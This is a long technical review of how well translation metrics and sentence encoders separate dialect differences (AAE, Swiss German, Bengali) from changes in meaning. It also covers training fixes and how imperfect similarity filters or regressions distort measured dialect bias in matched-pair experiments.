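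So a large drop in score from dialect is tolerable if it is the same for every pair. It almost certainly isn't, because dialect density (how many dialect features a text contains for its length) varies a lot between tweets. If the drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, a rewrite that misreads a tweet with one AAE feature could score 0.93, and a perfect rewrite of a tweet full of them could score 0.80. A researcher who wants to filter matched pairs therefore needs to know how much the drop varies and whether a faithful rewrite outscores an unfaithful rewrite of the same tweet, neither of which Sun's success rate measures.

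### Treated or punished for injuries

Like AAE, Swiss German has no official spelling, so two people from Bern can write the same sentence with different vowels in half the words. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023) adapted Sun's test to such dialects in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*.

The researchers had ten machine translation systems translate English news into the Bern dialect and ten into the Zurich dialect, and native speakers rated the output. If two different translations of a sentence both got a perfect rating, the researchers treated them as equivalent. They then made a third version by changing a word or phrase in one of the two by hand. In one example, versions A and B both say that six members of staff have been treated for injuries, but A spells the number "sechs" and B spells it "sächs". Version C copies most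 of A but says that the staff were punished.

Most of the measures compare each version with a human reference translation, and some only with the English source. Each version gets its own score, and a measure succeeds on a triple if

|s(A) − s(B)| < min(s(A), s(B)) − s(C)

The difference between the two correct versions' scores must be smaller than the difference between the lower of those scores and the altered version's score. If the correct versions A and B score 0.80 and 0.70 and the altered version C scores 0.65, the measure fails even though it ranks C last, because 0.10 is more than 0.05. The measure would pass only if C scored below 0.60. Sun's rule does not require this margin, so the two sets of success rates are not comparable.

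| Existing measure | Bern | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| BLEU | 0.135 | 0.194 |
| COMET-20-QE | 0.131 | 0.161 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.240 | 0.290 |
| COMET-22 | 0.243 | 0.306 |
| COMET-20 | 0.250 | 0.298 |

The four COMET measures were built on a language model whose training data included no Swiss German, then trained on people's ratings of translations. Only COMET-20-QE and COMET-Kiwi work without a reference translation.

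Aepli and colleagues call these rates extremely low and note that even the best of their own retrained measures stayed far below "a random success rate of 50%". But 50% is the chance rate for Sun's test, which compares two scores. This test compares three and requires a margin. Suppose a measure gave A, B and C independent random scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The altered version would come last one time in three. The middle score would then be equally likely to lie nearer the top one or the bottom one, so the rule would hold in half of those cases, or about 17% of the time overall.

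COMET-20, COMET-22 and COMET-Kiwi did clearly better than the 17% expected from random scores, and chrF and COMET-20-QE did slightly worse. A measure can do much worse than random. One that looked only at spelling would give A and C nearly the same score, because C is a copy of A with one change, and would fail on almost every triple. The learned measures evidently picked up something about meaning, but they still failed on more than two-thirds of the items, which is a poor result even without the comparison to 50%. Some of those failures may be near misses, in which the altered version came last but by too small a margin.

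The same measures did very well when their scores were averaged. Across the ten systems for each dialect, COMET-22's average scores had a correlation of about 0.90 with the average human ratings. On single sentences, its Kendall correlation with human ratings was only 0.18 for Bern and 0.21 for Zurich, where 0 means no agreement about the order and 1 means full agreement. Averaging cancels many errors on individual sentences, so average scores are fine for comparing translation systems, but they don't help an experimenter decide whether to keep a particular pair.

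Newer translation measures still have this problem. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) reports that a larger COMET model gives lower scores to translations that correctly use dialectal Arabic, because it favours Modern Standard Arabic. Supplying a reference translation helped only partly.

### Sentence encoders and rewritten claims

Sentence encoders learn from different data than BLEURT and COMET, so they could be better or worse at the same task.

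The closest comparison to Sun's that uses actual sentence encoders comes from fact-checking. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) studied systems that take a tweet and look for a published fact-check of the same claim. They had GPT-4o rewrite the tweets in several ways, including into AAE and with an added negation, and used a second GPT-4o step to discard rewrites that no longer fitted the fact-check. They then measured how much worse the search became. If a tweet has one matching fact-check, the search scores 1 point for ranking it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, with nothing below twentieth place. The table gives the change in the average score, in hundredths of a point, for four of the encoders on two collections, one of short fact-checked claims and the other of full articles.

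| Encoder | AAE, short claims | Negation, short claims | AAE, articles | Negation, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | −6.7 | +3.5 | −7.1 | +2.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | −3.8 | +0.2 | −6.9 | −0.4 |
| sentence-t5-large | +0.8 | −27.2 | −5.5 | −16.7 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −3.2 | +0.1 |

A fact-checker wants negation to cause only a small loss, since the negated tweet should still lead to the same article. For someone who wants to control for meaning, a small loss is a problem, because negation changes the meaning. With the two small general-purpose encoders at the top of the table, rewriting a tweet in AAE caused a larger loss than adding "not" to it. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in translation measures. NV-Embed-v2, a much larger encoder built from a language model, also lost more from the AAE rewrite than from negation, though both losses were smaller.

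Sentence-t5-large is the exception by a wide margin. It also did best overall in Li's tests of small meaning edits. Magomere and colleagues suggest that this is because it was trained to separate contradictory sentences. So a change of dialect does not always lower the score more than a change of meaning, at least where the change of meaning is a plain negation.

These figures can't be turned into success rates, because the search ranks each tweet against thousands of fact-checks, most of them on other topics. When a tweet about Covid-19 and flu is negated, its cosine with the right fact-check may fall by 0.1 and still be higher than its cosine with any other. The AAE tweets also came from GPT-4o, and a model checking its own kind of output could miss a misused "be". Still, the results are a reason to distrust all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2 as a check on AAE pairs until someone has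 compared the cosines directly.

### A similarity benchmark in AAE

In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) used grammatical rules and a word list to convert several SAE benchmarks, including the STS Benchmark, into AAE. They trained RoBERTa, a language model in the BERT family, to predict the STS Benchmark's human ratings from SAE text. The correlation between its predictions and those ratings, multiplied by 100, was 89.4 on the SAE test, 88.5 on the converted test, and 88.2 on a version that AAE speakers had approved or retranslated.

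The conversion changed rather little, so a loss of about one point is only weak reassurance. The rule for "been" and "done" affected 32% of the items, negative concord 9%, and each of the other listed rules 5% or less. The ten percentages add up to 60%, so those rules left at least 40% of the main sentences unchanged. The conversion has no rule for habitual "be".

The AAE speakers who validated the rules judged whether the converted sentences made sense grammatically. With "been" and "done", the majority accepted 95.4% of the conversions. That is good evidence that the sentences are possible AAE, but a sentence can be good AAE and still differ slightly in meaning from its source. RoBERTa also predicted a rating directly instead of comparing two embeddings. As with any score on this benchmark, much of the correlation can come from distinguishing related sentences from unrelated ones, which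 a dialect rewrite hardly affects.

A more worrying result in the same paper comes from a test in which RoBERTa classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ziems and colleagues took items it had got right and introduced one AAE feature at a time into the second sentence. Negative concord caused errors in 6.9% of 625 items, and in about two-thirds of those errors the model predicted a contradiction that wasn't there. "Been" and "done" caused errors in 3.1% of 457 items. RoBERTa is old now, but these are errors about meaning, caused by dialect features that should have made no difference, and an overall correlation on the STS Benchmark could easily hide them.

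### Scores that hardly move

Google's Gemini Embedding-001, a current commercial encoder, had a different problem in Bengali. In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate standard Bengali sentences into five regional dialects, then used the encoder to compare each translation with a human translation into the same dialect. The mean cosine similarity was between 0.961 and 0.984 for every dialect.

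Native speakers then rated 125 of the translations from 0 to 10 for how closely each matched the human version, without seeing any automatic scores. The cosines agreed poorly with these ratings. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.074. Sami and colleagues conclude that the encoder's scores fall in too narrow a range to separate better translations from worse ones in the same dialect.

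That coefficient makes the encoder look worse than it is. For two sets of scores with correlation r, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and means a₁ and a₂, it equals

2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (a₁ − a₂)²)

Cosines that cluster near 0.97 get a low concordance even if they rank the translations correctly, because their mean and spread don't match those of the human ratings. The ordinary correlation was 0.417. Rescaling the cosines to match the ratings' mean and spread would raise the concordance to 0.417 without changing their order, which is all that matters to a researcher who calibrates her own cut-off.

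The encoder's ranking of the items agreed only moderately with the speakers' ranking. Its rank correlation with them was 0.458, compared with 0.485 for chrF and 0.438 for BLEU. These differences mean little with 125 items, but a large modern encoder did no better than chrF, which counts shared character sequences. Some of the disagreement between the encoder and the speakers may not concern meaning, because the speakers were judging how well each item matched a dialect translation and could have marked it down for using a standard word in place of a regional one.

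Both texts in each Bengali comparison are in the same dialect, so the dialect can't have lowered the scores. The comparisons therefore test whether the encoder can tell a faithful version from a less faithful one, which is what a filter has to do within a set of matched pairs. The encoder was only moderately good at this, which the mean of 0.97 did not show.

### The test that is missing

No study of a current sentence encoder appears to have compared faithful AAE versions with small meaning edits and reported a success rate, though the parts of that experiment exist separately. Li and colleagues compared small meaning edits with SAE paraphrases. *ALEE* makes the same kind of comparison, but with a translation in another language instead of a paraphrase. Its encoders include EmbeddingGemma, which Yang used on the AAE tweets without small meaning edits.

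Yang found dialect outweighing meaning in one comparison, though it used gradients rather than embeddings. A gradient is the direction in which training on a text pushes a language model's weights. The gradients for the SAE and AAE versions of a reasoning problem were less similar than those for two unrelated SAE texts. This result may not carry over to embeddings, because a language model learns to predict exact words, so spelling and grammar affect its gradients directly, whereas developers train encoders to give paraphrases similar embeddings. Still, it shows that what a model computes from two texts isn't always more similar when they have the same meaning.

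The missing test would take little work, because native speakers have already accepted about 140 of the Groenwold pairs as equivalent. As in Sun's test, a researcher could make a small edit to the SAE version of each pair and check whether the AAE tweet or the edited sentence has the higher cosine with the original SAE version. She could then compare the AAE tweet's cosine with the original SAE version and with a deliberate misreading, such as "finally" for "finna" or "is" for habitual "be". The second comparison matters more for a matched pair, since both candidates are in SAE and dialect can't give either an advantage. With 140 pairs, she could tell a success rate of 0.65 from guessing but not one of 0.55, though an encoder that only reaches 0.65 would be of little use as a filter anyway.

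## Can an embedding model be trained to ignore dialect?

Developers can make an encoder less sensitive to dialect in three main ways. They can continue its pre-training, in which it learns to predict words, on dialect text so that it learns how people use words like "finna" in context. They can add random typos to the training text so that the model gets used to words that the tokenizer splits into odd pieces. Or they can use matched pairs as positive examples and train the encoder to give both versions the same embedding.

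Each of these methods has worked to some extent on some dialects. But most of the experiments measured something other than sentence similarity, and few tested whether the encoder still separated sentences with different meanings.

### Learning to recognise dialects

Sun and colleagues added a training stage called NANO to try to fix the weakness they had found in translation measures. It teaches a model to recognise dialects rather than ignore them. They started from mT5, a multilingual language model, and labelled sentences from its web training data by language and region. English from a web address ending in ".in", for example, counted as Indian English. The model was then given a sentence and the name of a variety, and had to predict whether the sentence was acceptable in that variety. Half of the examples were acceptable. Afterwards, the team trained the model on human ratings of translations,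 as BLEURT's developers had done.

They expected that explicit knowledge of dialect would make the scores more robust. This is plausible, since a model that recognises a phrase as Indian English should be less likely to treat it as an error. The table gives the success rates, meaning the share of items on which the dialect rewrite scored higher than the small meaning edit.

| Model size | English, without → with NANO | Portuguese | Mandarin |
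|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.45 |
| XL | 0.55 → 0.54 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| XXL | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.74 |

NANO raised the XL model's success rate by eight points in both Portuguese and Mandarin. It barely changed the success rates of the XXL model, whose larger size alone had already raised the Portuguese rate to 0.82. But it widened that model's average margin between dialect rewrites and meaning edits, from 0.12 to 0.15 in Portuguese and from 0.15 to 0.19 in English, so it may have made the correct rankings more decisive without increasing their number.

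Using a larger encoder helped much less for English, where a score of 0.57 on the small test set is hard to distinguish from chance. One possible reason for the difference is that Brazilian and European Portuguese both have standard written forms and plenty of text on the web, whereas Indian English features such as the emphatic "only" are rarer in writing. AAE may be closer to Indian English in this respect, so a larger encoder may not solve the problem there.

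NANO improves the comparison of meaning, at least for mid-sized models. But these models read both texts together and output a score instead of a separate embedding for each text, so the results may not carry over to cosine similarity.

### Dialect text and deliberate typos

Aepli and colleagues tried both further pre-training and noise on their Swiss German test, where random scores would succeed about 17% of the time. Their baseline, a COMET measure they trained themselves, succeeded on 22.1% of the Bern items and 23.4% of the Zurich items. Further pre-training of its underlying language model on 500,000 Swiss German sentences raised these rates to 32.0% and 34.7%. For the noise method, they changed, deleted or added one character in 15% of the tokens while training the measure on human ratings, which gave 23.7% and 29.0%. Combining the two methods worked slightly worse than further pre-training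 alone.

A measure that used no reference translation gained even more from the dialect text, rising from 12.7% to 29.2% for Bern. The improvements are large for a single web crawl, but the best version still failed on about two items in three. The extra pre-training also hurt performance on other languages, though adding text in several languages reduced the loss. As with NANO, the task was scoring translations, which involves comparing meaning but not comparing embeddings.

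Adding noise to training text can help a model even with dialects it has hardly seen. To find out why, Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, continued pre-training Llama-2-7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text, nearly all of it in the standard varieties. They left the text clean or altered it in one of four ways, then froze the model and trained simple classifiers on its hidden states. The tasks included identifying a text's topic or what a user wants from a voice assistant. Average dialect scores improved in 43 of 45 comparisons, with a mean gain of 3.0 points. Accuracy at recognising requests in German dialect rose from 61.1% to 65.4% after training on clean text and to 71.2% after training on text with typos.

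Tokenization is part of the explanation. Standard German averaged 1.78 tokens per word, German dialects 1.88, and standard German with typos 1.96, so typos break words up much as dialect spellings do. Training on typos also raised the cosine between standard German sentences and their dialect versions from 0.783 to 0.902. The gains from training on typos correlated strongly with the rise in this cosine (0.81), but hardly at all with improvement in the model's text prediction.

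Srivastava and Chiang report higher cosines for matched pairs but no cosines for sentences with different meanings. Those may have risen too, in which case the increase may not help an experimenter control for meaning. Training on clean standard text alone raised the German matched-pair cosine to 0.852, which accounts for more than half of the total increase.

The classifiers show that the vectors still make a coarse distinction between kinds of request. In one example, the model trained on typos correctly recognises a South Tyrolean request to set an alarm for 10 in the morning, but a request for 11 would have the same label. Slot filling, which means picking out details such as the time, improved only from 14.7 to 18.7 points out of 100 on German dialects.

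Training on misspellings also can't teach a model a dialect's grammar. The "be" in "He be working" is a common word, spelled correctly, and learning to handle typos doesn't help a model learn that the word marks a habitual action.

### Pulling two versions together

The best evidence that training can directly improve a sentence encoder comes from work on social media spelling. *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2024) trained a student encoder to match a fixed teacher, the existing encoder LASER. LASER embedded a standard English sentence, and the student embedded a copy to which programs had often added typos, abbreviations or slang. Training reduced the squared distance between the two vectors over two million sentences.

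Each encoder was then tested on matching altered sentences to their standard originals. The candidates included near-copies of the originals with a changed name, number or causal relation. On sentences with a mixture of alterations, LASER had an error rate of 13.2%, compared with 1.2% for the student, RoLASER. RoLASER's STS Benchmark score hardly changed. So an encoder can be trained to ignore a good deal of variation in spelling and slang while still distinguishing small changes of meaning.

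This result is encouraging, but the same programs altered both the training and the test sentences. Learning that "ppl" means "people" is also easier than learning what stressed "BIN" means. On real Reddit sentences, where the candidates included no near-copies, the error rate fell from 4.1% to 2.3%.

Nishimwe and colleagues also trained a student that read individual characters. On the altered sentences, it reduced the average cosine distance between the two versions from LASER's 0.05 to 0.01, but it chose wrongly 15.7% of the time, more often than LASER. A researcher who looked only at the similarity of matched pairs would have thought it was better than LASER.

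In *TADA*, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) applied the same idea to dialect grammar. They used rules to turn 1,000 SAE sentences into a dialect, then trained small layers added to RoBERTa to bring each dialect sentence's vector close to the one the unmodified model gave the SAE sentence. They also trained a second network to distinguish the two dialects' representations, and trained the added layers to make it fail.

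On AAE versions of seven language tasks, the average score rose from 74.7 to 77.5. About three-quarters of that gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. On the STS Benchmark, the score rose from 88.7 to 89.6, about halfway to the SAE score of 90.5. RoBERTa had learned to predict the similarity ratings, so this small improvement was in its predictions, not in the cosine. The training contained no sentences with slightly different meanings, so it did not penalise the model for confusing them.

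### The encoder learns whatever the pairs equate

Suppose that one of the training pairs is "He be working" and "He is working", which loses the habitual meaning. Write f for the encoder in training and f₀ for the fixed one. The training minimises

‖f(He be working) − f₀(He is working)‖

If the training succeeds completely, "He be working" and the wrong SAE version have identical vectors, and their cosine is 1. The cosine between "He be working" and the better version, "He is usually working", then equals the cosine between the two SAE versions, which is below 1. The encoder ranks the wrong version first as a result of its training.

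If the training pairs give different meanings for the same sentence and the context doesn't show which is right, an encoder trained to minimise squared distance does best by mapping the sentence to the average of the target embeddings. With three pairs that use "is working" for every one that uses "is usually working", the embedding ends up three-quarters of the way from the right version to the wrong one. Nishimwe and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with "smh", which can mean "shaking my head" or "so much hate" and which their method would try to map to the same place.

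Matched pairs are therefore a risky source of training data for a tool meant to check matched pairs. An encoder trained on the Groenwold tweets would learn any mistake the crowd workers made regularly, and then give high scores to other pairs with the same mistake.

An encoder can learn too much even from accurate pairs. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that misunderstand dialect words, such as "whip" for a car in AAE. They made pairs of prompts that differ in one word and kept only those that two speakers of the dialect judged exact and unambiguous. They then trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to give each dialect prompt the embedding that the original encoder gave its SAE counterpart.

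The average score for how well pictures matched the intended scene rose from 57.8 to 78.0 on dialect prompts but fell from 72.8 to 46.3 on SAE prompts that used the same words in their SAE senses. The encoder had learned the dialect meaning of words like "whip" and lost much of the SAE meaning.

Zhou and colleagues repaired most of the damage by adding such SAE prompts to the training and requiring the encoder to keep their original embeddings. They also penalised changes in how it related ordinary captions to images. The score on the SAE senses recovered to 71.2, and the dialect score stayed at 77.7. These scores show that the training data must include cases where a dialect word and its usual SAE counterpart are not equivalent. They measure pictures, however, so they don't show whether the new encoder compares sentences any better.

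### Taking style out of the embedding

A researcher could try to split an encoder's embedding into a part for meaning and a part for style, then compare only the meaning parts. This would be an alternative to retraining the encoder to ignore dialect.

Yamauchi and Aizawa found that style needs to be explicitly separated from meaning, because add-ons were usually much worse at recognising a particular style if they hadn't been trained on it. The add-ons for meaning were far more alike. Their scores on the BERT encoder correlated above 0.9 with one another, even though their training datasets defined sameness differently. Yamauchi and Aizawa suggest that some of these add-ons missed the finer distinctions in their training data and relied on a common notion of similarity instead. A separate component for meaning might therefore still confuse sentences that share most of their words.

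*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports that existing style embeddings still contain a lot of information about content, and proposes a method to separate the two more thoroughly. It splits each embedding into a content part and a style part. Training requires that texts with the same content have similar content parts, that texts with the same style have similar style parts, and that the two parts together can reconstruct the original embedding. A fourth requirement is that the possible values of one part don't depend on the other. Under suitable assumptions, the separation is provably perfect if the first three requirements are fully met. But someone has to identify which texts have the same content, so a mistranslated pair would mislead this method too.

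Another method takes less compute because it edits the embeddings and leaves the encoder unchanged. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) label each text with an attribute they want to remove, such as its language. They then change the embeddings just enough that no linear classifier can predict the label better than by always guessing the most common one. In one multilingual search, the share of documents whose counterpart came up first rose from 0.18 to 0.83. However, the labels were languages and sources, not dialects.

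With the labels "AAE" and "SAE", the method would give the two groups the same average embedding. That would remove a constant dialect effect, but not the part that varies with dialect density. It could also hide systematic errors in the rewrites. If rewriters regularly rewrote habitual actions as single events, the average difference between the groups would include the lost habitual meaning, and the method would remove it along with the dialect effect. Fan and colleagues warn that erasure can distort meaning correlated with the label.

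### Training on near-misses

To be useful as a meaning control, an encoder has to bring true equivalents together and keep near-misses apart, and it needs examples of both. With a single contrasting sentence, the training loss described earlier becomes

log [ 1 + exp((sₙ − sₚ)/τ) ]

where sₚ is the cosine with the true partner and sₙ the cosine with the other sentence. Take sₚ = 0.90 and τ = 0.05. The usual contrast, an unrelated sentence, might score 0.20. That gives a loss of less than a millionth, so the encoder has almost nothing to learn from it. A near-miss at 0.95 gives a loss of 1.31, which pushes the encoder to correct the order.

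Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, trained a small encoder this way on 66,610 triplets. Each triplet contained an original text, a rewrite in a different style with the same facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium for magnesium. The encoder placed the rewrite closer to the original than the near-copy was in 0.42% of the test triplets before training and 29.37% afterwards.

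That is a big change, but the result is still poor. The average cosine was now higher for the true rewrites (0.982) than for the altered copies (0.949), but the altered copy still scored higher in most triplets, usually by a small margin. The scores also moved closer together. On a separate set of sentence pairs, the gap in average cosine between contradictory pairs and pairs where one sentence follows from the other shrank from 0.22 to 0.08, which would make a cut-off harder to place. Adeola's task was harder than dialect in one respect, because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. A language model wrote all of them, and nobody checked how often a rewrite changed a fact by accident.

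*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) had more success with negation. An encoder trained on equivalent concepts and near-misses scored 0.980 out of 1 on a test of detecting negated versions. It found the right paraphrase among its top ten results for 65.6% of phrases, down from 70.4%. But the figure also fell, to 65.5%, for a version trained without near-misses, so the near-misses probably didn't cause the drop.

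For AAE, each training example would need a sentence by an AAE speaker, a faithful SAE version and a plausible misreading. "He be working" could be paired with "He is usually working" as the faithful version and "He is working" as the misreading. This example alone might only teach the encoder to favor sentences containing "usually". The data should therefore also include "He working", for which the two SAE sentences swap roles, so that only the AAE grammar determines which one is right. Training would also need SAE sentences whose embeddings must stay the same, as in DialectGen, and the encoder would need to be tested on AAE features left out of training.

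Fluent speakers would have to write or approve all of this. Held and colleagues used only 1,000 pairs so that human translations could feasibly replace the rule-made ones. Adeola's much larger set was only partly successful. For a single experiment with a collection the size of Groenwold's, having the speakers check the pairs directly would probably be less work than training an encoder, which makes more sense if many later experiments will use it.

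## How does an imperfect check distort the measured bias?

An encoder responds to dialect as well as meaning, so filtering or adjusting by its score also changes how much different AAE texts contribute to the result. This can make the measured bias too high or too low.

### One score for two unknowns

Suppose each pair gives a gap, such as the log ratio from matched guise probing. The gap for pair i is roughly

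gapᵢ = Bᵢ + Mᵢ + noise

where Bᵢ is the dialect effect, which the experimenter wants to measure, and Mᵢ is the effect of any difference in meaning. Mᵢ is zero for an equivalent pair. Over many pairs the noise averages out, so the mean gap is the mean dialect effect plus the mean effect of drift.

The similarity score mixes two things as well:

simᵢ = 1 − a·mᵢ − b·dᵢ + noise

Here mᵢ is the size of the meaning difference, dᵢ is the dialect density, and the positive numbers a and b are how strongly each lowers the encoder's score. b is positive because dialect lowers the score even when the meaning is intact. Real encoders don't follow such a simple formula, but the argument holds as long as meaning difference and dialect density both lower the score.

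We therefore can't tell from the score alone which of the two lowered it. The size of the meaning difference, mᵢ, also poorly predicts its effect on the judgement, Mᵢ. Replacing "late" with "early" hardly changes an embedding but could reverse a judgement about reliability.

This is why a high average similarity sets no limit on the gap due to drift. If a share p of the pairs has drifted, and drift changes the gap in those pairs by D on average, it adds p × D to the mean gap. The average similarity can limit p only if every drift lowers the score by at least some known amount k. In that case p × k can be no larger than 1 minus the average, so

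p ≤ (1 − average similarity) / k

With the average of 0.92 on Yang's tweets and a k of 0.05, the limit on D is 0.08/0.05, or 1.6. D is a share and can't exceed 1, so this average doesn't constrain it. Even an average of 0.98 would allow 40% of the pairs to have drifted. The limit would be higher still if k were smaller than 0.05, and it could be smaller, since adding "not" to a long sentence can leave its cosine at 0.98.

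### A filter that discards the wrong pairs

A threshold filter with cut-off c keeps a pair, ignoring noise, when

a·mᵢ + b·dᵢ < 1 − c

For an equivalent pair, mᵢ is zero and the condition becomes dᵢ < (1 − c)/b, so the filter only limits dialect density. A drifted pair passes when a·mᵢ < 1 − c − b·dᵢ, so a pair with less AAE can drift further in meaning and still pass.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 pairs have drifted, which is about the rate at which native speakers rejected Groenwold's pairs.

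| Pairs | Gap | Before the filter | Removed | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, lightly dialectal | 0.10 | 450 | 45 | 405 |
| Equivalent, heavily dialectal | 0.30 | 450 | 270 | 180 |
| Drifted | 1.20 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The true effect among the equivalent pairs is 0.20, the average of 0.10 and 0.30. The raw mean over all 1,000 pairs is 0.30, because drift adds 0.10. The filter leaves 655 pairs with a mean of about 0.27. This looks like an improvement, since the estimate is closer to 0.20 and the researcher can say she controlled for meaning.

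But the filter has slightly increased the drifted share, from 10% to 10.7%, because it removed 30% of the drifted pairs and 35% of the equivalent ones. The mean fell because the filter removed most of the heavily dialectal pairs, and the effect among the remaining equivalent pairs is only about 0.16. Drift now pushes the estimate up by 0.11, and the loss of heavily dialectal pairs pushes it down by 0.04. The new estimate of 0.27 is closer to the truth than 0.30 only because these two errors partly cancel.

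The two errors may not cancel. Suppose drift made the SAE versions sound worse, so that the drifted pairs had a gap of −0.80. The raw mean would then be 0.10, and the same filter would lower it to 0.06. Both errors would make the measured bias too small, and the filtered estimate would be less than a third of the true effect.

Some evidence supports the example's assumption that models penalise heavy dialect more. Hofmann and colleagues found that the stereotypes from 1933 were more strongly tied to texts dense in AAE features (a strength of 0.069) than to texts with few (0.029). Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion classifiers on tweets from Los Angeles. One popular model, SpanEmo, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets in general American English and 60% of those in AAE. The two sets of tweets were written independently, so different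 topics may explain some of the difference.

The other assumption is that the filter removes heavily dialectal pairs more often. No published study seems to have measured this for AAE, but something similar happened with Vietnamese paraphrases. *VWEN* (2026) sorted pairs by how far their wording and sentence structure diverged. A cut-off of 0.8 on BERTScore, which compares the vectors of individual tokens, removed every pair in the high-divergence group. The paper ended up using BERTScore only to discard garbage, with a cut-off of 0.30.

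A strict filter can also reject most of the valid pairs. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a language model judged whether sentences were paraphrases, and a strict confidence threshold accepted only about 6.5% of the truly equivalent pairs. The paper defends this for training data, where losing good pairs only makes the dataset smaller. In a bias experiment, the loss would be harmless only if the rejected pairs resembled the accepted ones.

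### Regression has the same problem

Instead of filtering, a researcher could regress the gap on 1 − sim and take the intercept as the gap between versions with a similarity of 1. In the invented example, let the lightly dialectal pairs score 0.95, the heavily dialectal ones 0.85 and the drifted ones 0.90. The best-fitting line through all 1,000 pairs is

gap = 0.10 + 2(1 − sim)

The intercept of 0.10 is half the true effect, and it comes from the drifted pairs, not from dialect bias. Those pairs add 0.10 to the mean. Without them, the line would pass through a gap of 0.10 at a similarity of 0.95 and a gap of 0.30 at 0.85, which gives an intercept of zero. The regression attributes the entire dialect effect to low similarity and removes it. Other similarity scores would give a less extreme answer.

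### What causal inference has found about text

Researchers who estimate causal effects from text have met these problems in other settings. They usually worry about confounders, which *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) defines as variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome. In a dialect experiment, the treatment is the dialect and the outcome is the model's judgement. Drift accompanies the change of dialect and affects the judgement, so it biases the comparison much as a confounder would, though it isn't strictly one because it doesn't cause the change of dialect.

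*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes the isolated effect of one property of a text from its natural effect, which includes the effects of everything that usually comes with that property. Matched pairs are meant to estimate the isolated effect of dialect, while Hofmann's comparison of unrelated tweets gives something closer to the natural effect.

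Similarity is a noisy proxy for sameness of meaning, which the experimenter wants to adjust for but can't measure directly. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, explains that adjusting for an error-prone proxy generally leaves some bias. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, used a language model to guess from hospital notes whether a patient had a condition such as heart disease, then adjusted for the guess as if it were the diagnosis. The estimates had a large bias for every condition they tested.

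Similarity is also flawed because the treatment itself changes it. In *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022) simulated a case where this matters. They used GPT-2 to generate documents in which some paragraphs reflected a hidden confounder and others reflected the treatment, with a true treatment effect of 5.

| Adjustment | Estimated effect |
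|---|---|
| None for the hidden confounder | −2.3 |
| For the full documents | −7.0 |
| After removing the paragraphs about the treatment | 3.5 |
| After removing those and some about the confounder | −2.9 |

Adjusting for the full text was worse than not adjusting for the confounder at all. This is one simulation with invented quantities, so its numbers don't carry over to dialect. But it shows that researchers can't justify adjusting for similarity by saying it must be better than not adjusting.

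### When the vectors reveal the dialect

A researcher might instead adjust for the embeddings themselves, hoping that hundreds of numbers will capture meaning better than one score. This requires AAE and SAE texts with similar embeddings, a condition known as overlap. If dialect can be identified from the embeddings, there may be almost no such texts.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, put a limit on this. Let R be the lowest error rate with which any classifier could tell the two dialects apart from the embeddings. Call a text comparable if its probability of being AAE, given its embedding, lies between α and 1 − α. Then

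share of comparable texts ≤ R / α

Even the best classifier misclassifies a comparable text with probability at least α, so comparable texts alone contribute at least α times their share of the texts to the overall error.

Yang trained classifiers to recognise AAE from the hidden states of nine language models answering reasoning problems. The classifiers were at least 99.0% accurate for every model, so R is at most about 0.01. With α set to 0.1, no more than 10% of the texts are comparable. Sentence embeddings may reveal less about dialect than these hidden states do. A researcher can test this by training the same kind of classifier on her own embeddings. This is worth checking because, in Lin and colleagues' study of weight-loss drugs, a sentence embedding called MPNet had much worse overlap than any other representation of the text.

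Erasing the dialect from the embeddings, as Fan's method would, doesn't solve this. When Neubrander and colleagues erased all linear traces of the treatment in a simulation, they got the same bias as with no adjustment (0.110, for a true effect of 0.5), because the erasure had also removed the information they needed. Masking, which hides the words that define the treatment before a model learns from the text, reduced the bias to about 0.01.

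Masking is a bad fit for AAE because the words that mark the dialect are often the ones a rewriter gets wrong. With the verb hidden, "He be working" and "He is working" both become "He ... working", so the comparison can't detect the drift in meaning. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, words that define a treatment may also carry information needed for the adjustment.

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes learning a representation that keeps only the information needed to account for confounding. This is the right goal, but for dialect it again requires a way to tell differences in meaning from differences in form.

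### An encoder related to the models it checks

The discussion so far has assumed that the encoder's errors are unrelated to the rewriter and the audited model, but they may have a common source, as with EmbeddingGemma and the Gemma 3 models that Yang audits. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) report in *EmbeddingGemma* that Google started from a Gemma 3 model, trained it further on Gemma 3's own pre-training data, and turned part of the result into the encoder. The team then trained the encoder to imitate the vectors of a larger Google encoder, Gemini Embedding, and reused some of that encoder's synthetic training data. Yang mentions the connection to Gemma as one reason for choosing EmbeddingGemma.

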